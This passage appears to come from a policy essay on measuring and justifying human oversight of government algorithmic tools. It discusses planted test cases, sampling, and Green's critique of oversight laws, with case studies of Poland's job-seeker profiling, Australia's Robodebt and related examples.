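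Agencies can easily count how often officials follow a tool. Auditors found that officials agreed with Spain's VioGén system in 95% of cases. If a tool made 10,000 recommendations and 500 were wrong, officials who overrode only those 500 would also agree with it in 95% of cases, and no errors would remain.

Officials who overrode 5% of cases at random would also agree with the system in 95% of cases. They would correct 25 of the 500 errors and wrongly override 475 correct recommendations, leaving 950 errors. Their d′ would be 0. The officials with a 60% hit rate override 680 cases, so they agree with the system in 93.2%. That agreement rate doesn't show that their performance falls between that of the other two groups.

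Near-total agreement with a tool that is known to make many errors is still a warning sign.

### Planted test cases

Airports measure security officers' hit rates with Threat Image Projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of real baggage without warning. After each one, the system shows the officer whether she found it and stores the result. The EDPS recommends the method as a model for overseeing automated decisions, because people who rarely see an error become less vigilant and the planted images give them practice and feedback.

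*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport detected an average of 88% of the threats planted in X-ray images. At many airports, officers who fall below a minimum rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. But when 51 officers rated a sample of 600 images, they considered about a third of the planted threats unrealistic. Some seemed to pass through other objects, and others lay where no attacker would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray, compared with 8% of those with a bag or suitcase. The researchers conclude that the method probably overstates how many real threats officers find. They still consider it useful for comparing officers, since those who do well on planted images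 also do better in certification tests.

A benefits agency could add copies of closed files to an official's queue, some with a faulty recommendation and some with a correct one. It needs both, because an official who overrides everything would catch every planted error. The planted errors should resemble the ones the tool makes. If every test file has an employer's letter on the first page, for example, officials will learn to recognise the test files.

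Planted cases only measure whether officials catch errors that someone has thought of. If nobody at the agency has noticed that the tool ignores the rule on back pay, nobody will plant that error. Frequent tests also change the behaviour they measure. Sterchi and colleagues describe experiments in which people found fewer prohibited items, and raised fewer false alarms, when such items were rare. Officials who meet a planted error every day may therefore be more suspicious than colleagues who see only the tool's own mistakes. This may make them more vigilant, but the measured hit rate then applies only to offices that keep running the tests.

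In baggage screening, the system reveals the planted image before the bag moves on, so the passenger loses a few seconds at most. Altering the recommendation in a real benefit applicant's file could leave her without money for rent. An agency should therefore plant errors only in separate test files that cannot trigger a notice or a payment. For decisions about urgent protection, such as the police response to domestic violence, even a fictitious case is improper on a live shift if it takes an officer's attention away from someone in danger. Using fictitious cases in court is also doubtful, because a judge should not unknowingly hear an invented dispute. Police officers and judges can work through test cases in training instead. Using copies of asylum interviews as test cases also raises a privacy concern, because they contain intimate details that may identify the person even without a name.

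The agency should tell officials that it uses test files, but not which ones. It should also interpret individual scores cautiously. An official who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has a measured hit rate of 60%, but her true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. If managers punish low scores, officials may protect themselves by overriding the system more often in real cases.

### Blind second decisions and samples

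A blind second decision is a parallel review of a real case in which the second official sees neither the first decision nor the tool's output. Comparing the two decisions can reveal errors nobody anticipated, but a disagreement does not show who is right. Suppose the tool gets 500 of 10,000 files wrong, the second official independently gets 5% wrong, and each decision is simply a grant or a refusal. She would disagree with 475 of the 500 wrong outputs, but also with 475 of the 9,500 correct ones. Half of the disagreements would be her own mistakes, so a third person has to examine them. As in any parallel review, the comparison does not reveal mistakes that both officials make.

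Deciding all 10,000 files a second time would roughly double the cost of the work, so most agencies will check a sample. The results depend heavily on how they draw it. An agency that reviews only overrides would find that 380 of 680 were mistaken, but would miss the 200 errors its officials accepted. It might then tell them to override less often.

A better plan is to check all 680 overrides and a random 1,000 of the 9,320 accepted recommendations. The sample of accepted recommendations should contain about 21 errors, which the agency can scale up to an estimate of 200. By chance, that estimate could easily fall anywhere between about 120 and 280, and the estimated hit rate between 71% and 52%. An agency needs a much larger sample if it wants separate rates for citizens and foreigners to find out whether officials protect one group less well.

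The EDPS warns that sample checks usually come too late to help the people whose cases are sampled, because reviewers look at decisions that have already taken effect. People outside the sample may never learn of an error. The EDPS recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the tool's confidence is low, and using the findings to change the tool and the training. An agency that checks risky cases more often must correct for this when it calculates overall rates, or the tool will look worse than it is.

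### Logs, objections and trials

Logs cover every case at little cost. If they record which documents the official opened, the agency can list all refusals in which nobody opened a letter from an employer. An unopened letter is a strong sign of a missing check, but an opened one is weaker evidence that a check took place, because the official may not have read it or understood why it matters. Staff who know that managers count clicks may also open every document for a second. Logs help an agency choose files for closer examination, but they don't contain H or F.

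Successful objections reveal errors that harmed people, including errors that no one in the agency had imagined, but they miss most errors. Suppose 150 of the 200 missed errors are wrong refusals, 30 of those applicants object, and 20 succeed. The agency would then see only 20 of the 200 errors. People who wrongly receive money seldom object, and many people who cannot read the letter or find help do not object either. Some objections succeed because the applicant sends a new document, so the official may have decided correctly on the original file. Agencies should record why each objection succeeded, and should not treat a low number of objections as evidence of quality.

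A pre-deployment trial can reveal a bad screen before it affects anyone. Officials work through past cases with known answers, some with the tool and some without, and researchers calculate both rates. Comparing the two groups shows whether the tool leads officials into mistakes they would not have made alone. The trial must also include the tool's real errors at a realistic frequency, unlike the Home Office's pilot, which used summaries that specialists had already checked.

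Trial participants know that researchers are watching, and a short trial cannot show how carefully they will check a tool's output after months of ordinary work. A good result is therefore a reason to start using the tool and to keep measuring oversight.

### From checklists to experiments

Regulators will have to decide how much of this they can demand as proof of the effective oversight that the AI Act requires. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025), a short position paper, describes options ranging from checklists to experiments.

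A checklist turns the Act's requirements into items that an auditor can tick. Examples include whether the overseer has been warned about her tendency to trust AI too much, has had adequate training and has a stop button. Product safety audits already work this way, so the approach is familiar and fairly cheap. But an agency could satisfy every item while its officials miss nearly all of the tool's errors. Auditors could also always add another item, such as the overseer's skills or how long she may work without a break. It is also unclear how often to repeat the audit, or whether evidence of failure should trigger a new one.

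Researchers could measure effectiveness directly by having people oversee a system for a set period and recording whether they notice faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. They could also compare several designs to find the one that works best. Such studies take time, money and people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction. Results from one office may not apply to another, and a software update or a change of staff may make them outdated. Because one study is often not enough, Langer and colleagues expect that some requirements will have to rest on reviews that combine many experiments.

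They suggest combining the two, for instance by adding an experiment when a checklist does not give a clear enough result. This rule would miss cases where the checklist gives a clear but wrong result. Better reasons to add an experiment would be serious possible harm, a poor result on planted cases, or a cluster of successful objections. The work could also follow the Act's division of duties. The provider would run one careful experiment on the screen, and each authority would then run a smaller test with its own officials, files and caseload. A small municipality would not have to design a study, although it would still need staff time for the test.

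Langer and colleagues also warn that without a concrete standard, small organisations may avoid AI because they cannot tell whether they comply, while others can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one. Requiring an agency to set its pass mark before the test would make that defence harder.

However, a single pass mark for H and F would not work for every tool. Officials with a hit rate of 60% and a false override rate of 4% would correct 300 errors but add 380 if the tool were wrong in 5% of 10,000 cases. If it were wrong in 10%, the same officials would correct 600 errors and add 360. The pass mark should instead limit the wrong refusals and wrong grants that remain after review, and the agency should have to show that these errors, weighted by seriousness, are fewer than if it had always followed the tool.

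## Whether human oversight can justify using a flawed tool

Suppose the benefits agency learns that its tool ignores the rule on back pay. The agency could suspend the tool until the provider repairs it, or keep using it and rely on officials to open the employers' letters. Keeping the tool in use is cheaper, and the agency can defend the choice by pointing out that a person makes every decision.

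Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that laws on human oversight invite this defence. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and ten of those concern American risk scores for criminal justice and child welfare. The other seven require "meaningful" human involvement but do not define it precisely.

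### Green's argument

Green's first premise is that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer. Even people with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as the matches actually were. American judges frequently detained defendants whom a risk tool had recommended for release. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

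Green infers that these policies lend legitimacy to flawed tools. If an agency doesn't trust a tool without frequent overrides, it should improve the tool or stop using it, but a promise of human review lets it keep using the tool as it is. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a score for the risk of reoffending at sentencing as long as they exercised their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use scores if they may never change a sentence, and that the court should have examined whether they were good enough if they may.

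The policies also shift blame from the people who choose a tool to those who operate it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the three companies behind the system blamed its operators. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The researcher Madeleine Elish, whom the EDPS cites, calls people in this position "moral crumple zones" because they protect the technology by taking the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the impact.

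This point about blame holds even if officials catch most errors, because agency leaders could still blame them for the rest. Even perfect oversight cannot fix a tool that is unjust when it works as intended, such as a surveillance system that violates human rights.

Green therefore wants agencies to justify a tool before they use it. In a written report, the agency would first have to show that the use does not violate fundamental rights. The tool's role would then depend on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the tool is:

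| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy tool | People decide, with the tool's help only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy tool | The tool decides mostly or entirely | People decide, with the tool's help only where research shows a benefit |

A trustworthy tool has passed rigorous tests for the task in question, and outsiders can examine its code and training data. Higher stakes call for a higher standard. If people will work with the tool, the agency must also test how they perform together, ideally with members of the public first and then with officials. None of the policies in the survey required such a test before deployment.

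The agency would then publish its report and could not use the tool until the public or a democratically accountable body had approved it. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where municipal departments need the city council's approval for surveillance technology.

The premise about human ability is too strong as a general rule. Green acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many faulty scores, and law students in the later Los Angeles trial corrected most of a tool's mistakes. But the proposal depends only on the weaker premise that nobody can assume a given group of officials will catch a given tool's errors. The evidence supports this premise well, and it is enough to place the burden of proof on the agency.

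### Job seekers in Poland

Poland's job centres could not afford to help everyone, so from 2014 their software used 24 pieces of information to assign each unemployed person to a profile. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas, reports that about 30% of people were assigned to the profile for those with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness or addiction. In practice, job centres offered this group little help.

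Early statistics showed that advisers changed the profile in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. According to the OECD, career counsellors had an average of 863 clients each in 2014. Career counsellors were a specialised group, however, and the average for all job-centre employees was 95.

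Poland's constitutional court, the Trybunał Konstytucyjny (2018), noted that the rules left open whether staff could correct the computer's result. Only the guidance for staff allowed this, and only if the adviser justified the change in detail.

The low override rate matters because there is independent evidence that the profiles were unsound. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the data were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of analysis. AlgorithmWatch reports that the national audit office concluded that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. Single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to end up in the profile that received little help.

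A better interface would have solved some of these problems. Advisers asked job seekers an open question about their main obstacle to finding work, but had to record the answer as one of 22 options. A free-text field could have preserved what the person said. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the ministry also advised staff to hide the questionnaire and the standard answers from job seekers to prevent abuse. If job seekers had seen the adviser's screen, they could have corrected a badly chosen option. Some might also have learned which answers led to more help, as happened once the scoring rules became public.

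But no interface design would have given advisers more time, protected them from their managers, or made the formula valid. An adviser who doubted a profile had no sound measure to compare it with, only her own impression of the person.

The Polish case supports Green's conclusion better than it supports the premise about human ability. The advisers' record does not show that they were unable to judge job seekers, because their working conditions gave them little chance to try. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, criticises earlier research for concentrating on people's cognitive limits, and finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shaped oversight in the job centres. A defender of human oversight could answer that the ministry should have given advisers more time, but the ministry had introduced profiling partly to save money and standardise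 decisions. An authority with those aims has little reason to pay for advisers to review every profile carefully.

Outside institutions ended the scheme. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the questions and scoring rules after a court dispute. The Human Rights Commissioner challenged the law before the Trybunał Konstytucyjny (2018), which held that parliament could not leave the rules on profiling to a ministerial regulation. The court accepted the lack of a separate appeal against a profile, so individual job seekers gained little from the judgment until the government abolished the system in 2019, five years after profiling began. A review before the launch, as Green proposes, might have spared many people a wrong profile.

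### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme had a more basic flaw. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual figures. Where fortnightly figures were missing, the scheme divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as evidence of fortnightly earnings.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income for the other half. Her annual income was A$26,000, or A$1,000 a fortnight on average. Robodebt would therefore count A$1,000 of unreported income in every fortnight she was on benefits, and calculate a debt from it.

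In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way had no lawful basis. A royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

The EDPS attributes the failure of human review mainly to targets that put volume first. This is true but incomplete, because a conscientious official with plenty of time could have checked the division, found it correct, and still sent an unlawful notice. To avoid that, she would have had to reject the averaging method itself.

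A clearer screen could have made that easier. A label such as "Average of annual income, no payslips on file" would have told staff that the figure was an assumption. But if staff had acted on it, they would have rejected every debt based on averaging alone and shut down much of the scheme, one file at a time. Management had set targets for the opposite, so the decision to stop had to come from people with authority over the method.

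Whether oversight can justify using a flawed tool therefore depends on the flaw. Human review cannot make a method acceptable if it has no legal basis. If the provider can repair a known error, such as the missing rule on back pay, oversight justifies using the tool for a short transition at most, during which officials calculate the income themselves in every case with an irregular deposit. Relying on officials is easiest to justify when the tool is sound but still makes some errors, and the agency has tested whether its officials catch them.

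### Oversight beyond the deciding official

Some researchers respond to the weakness of individual reviewers by adding other forms of control. Johann Laux applies an idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka called "institutionalised distrust". Democracies limit terms of office and let courts review decisions because they do not assume that people in power will behave well. Laux wants to treat the people who oversee AI in the same way. The EDPS summarises six principles, which a benefits agency could apply as follows:

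| Principle | Possible application |
|---|---|
| Justification | The agency publishes a report on why it needs the tool and what results it expects |
| Periodic mandates | Auditors serve for a fixed term, so they do not grow too close to the agency or provider |
| Collective decision-making | Several people or bodies supervise the tool |
| Limited institutional competence | Each body has a narrow task, and none controls the whole of oversight |
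| Justiciability and accountability | Applicants can challenge the agency in court |
| Transparency | The agency discloses how oversight works, whether it is genuine or symbolic, and how well it did in tests |

The duty to justify the tool and publish test results resembles Green's proposal. Under such a duty, the Polish ministry would have had to defend its formula even without a lawsuit. The other principles mostly protect against overseers who are biased or too close to the agency, so they would have done little for advisers who were short of time. The EDPS also warns that institutionalised distrust may fail if an organisation's own norms are biased, since people who share a bad target will probably agree with one another. Laux offers only "a general scaffolding" for local arrangements and does not promise safe systems.

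Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. In the real-time layer, someone corrects individual outputs before they cause harm, as when the benefits official replaces €2,700 with €900. In the systemic layer, developers or managers look at many cases together and change the tool, the staffing or the procedure. If they saw that many corrections involved back pay, they would add the missing rule. In the compliance layer, people with the power to enforce legal and contractual duties can order changes. Overseers who find a problem they cannot solve pass it to another layer.

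This framework conflicts with Green's argument less than it seems to. Green uses "human oversight" only for a person's judgment on a specific output, which is the framework's real-time layer. Much of what Green calls institutional oversight would belong to the other two layers. The main difference is that Green requires public approval before a tool goes into service, and the framework does not.

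Poland's scheme relied heavily on the real-time layer, and auditors and courts outside the employment service corrected it. Under Robodebt, the managers who should have noticed the pattern had set the targets themselves. Extra layers help only if the people in them are free to act on what they find. More layers can also blur responsibility. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the work to the other. Their four examples showed that the framework helps people plan oversight, but not whether it reduces errors.

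Institutional review can be a formality, just as an official's sign-off can. In 2020 the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Green's approval stage would therefore need a body with the power to refuse approval and enough expertise to understand the agency's report. A town council may provide little protection if it receives 200 pages of test results a week before the vote.

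### When the tool is more accurate than the official

A tool can also be better at a task than the people who check it. In a 1983 paper on industrial automation, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the irony that engineers automate a job because the machine does it better, then ask the operator to check that the machine is working properly. If few of the tool's outputs are wrong, overrides can add more errors than they correct.

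An official who is less accurate than the tool on average may still be more accurate on some types of file, so forbidding all overrides can leave in place errors that she would have corrected. Suppose the benefits tool gets 100 of 10,000 files wrong, including all 40 in which the applicant received back pay, because it always miscounts back pay. Officials who decide alone get 5% wrong, whatever the type of file. If they decided all 10,000 files, they would make 500 errors. If they decided only the 40 back-pay files and followed the tool in the rest, they would get about 2 of the 40 wrong, and the total would fall from 100 errors to about 62.

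An agency that can identify the 40 files should program the rule into the tool, along with every other exception it already knows. Officials then matter for the exceptions that nobody has listed, which are also the hardest to find without reviewing a great many correct outputs.

A tool may also be accurate about only part of the decision. A risk score can predict reoffending better than a judge and still omit other things the judge must weigh, so a judge who releases someone despite a high score has not necessarily made a mistake. Not every override is wise, however. Green cites evidence that American judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, a disparity that no legitimate purpose of discretion explains.

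When a decision requires little discretion and the tool has passed demanding tests, it may be better to automate openly than to have officials approve outputs they cannot improve. In the EU, a law would have to permit this. People would then at least know that their decision was automated. But they could ask for human review only after the harm had occurred, and Green points out that many lack the knowledge or means to do so. An agency could reduce this problem by automating approvals and leaving refusals to officials.

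### What officials would still be for

Unusual cases are a strong reason to keep officials involved, because a person can read a letter that the tool cannot process. The official has to recognise when a case falls outside what the tool can handle, but does not have to be more accurate than the tool overall. Gaube and colleagues treat taking over such cases as a less demanding goal than having the person and the tool together outperform either alone. They also warn that officials who rely on AI get less practice and may lose the expertise they need. An agency could let officials decide some files without the tool to maintain that expertise.

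Officials can also notice when a good tool becomes worse. The law may change, an employer may start to label payments differently, or a fault may corrupt the data, as in Allegheny County. This is another strong reason for human checks, but it does not require an official to check every case. Checking a well-chosen sample may be enough, provided that someone acts on the results.

Where the law gives officials discretion, that is a strong reason for human oversight. Accuracy figures cannot determine whether an agency should waive a debt out of compassion. Even then, a score can influence the official more than she realises. In simulated decisions, judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to risk when they saw a risk score. For hardship cases, it may be safer for the tool to collect the facts without giving a score. The argument from discretion has little force for the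 housing supplement, because officials have no discretion over it.

Legitimacy is a weaker reason. Green cites research in which people found algorithmic decisions less fair and trustworthy than human ones, and felt dehumanised when an algorithm evaluated them. Their preference deserves respect, but an official who merely signs the decision does not satisfy it, because she only makes the decision look more human than it was. A conversation in which she listens to the applicant and can change the result would be better, even if it took place in fewer cases.

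Responsibility alone is a poor reason to have an official review every output. A public authority can be responsible for an automated decision that no one has signed. Making the official solely responsible, as Italy's AI law does, may protect the people who chose the tool. A fairer rule would divide responsibility according to what each person could control. The official should answer for ignoring a letter on her screen if she had time to read it. The senior manager who approved the tool should sign the justification for it and answer for the errors that no official had a fair chance of catching.
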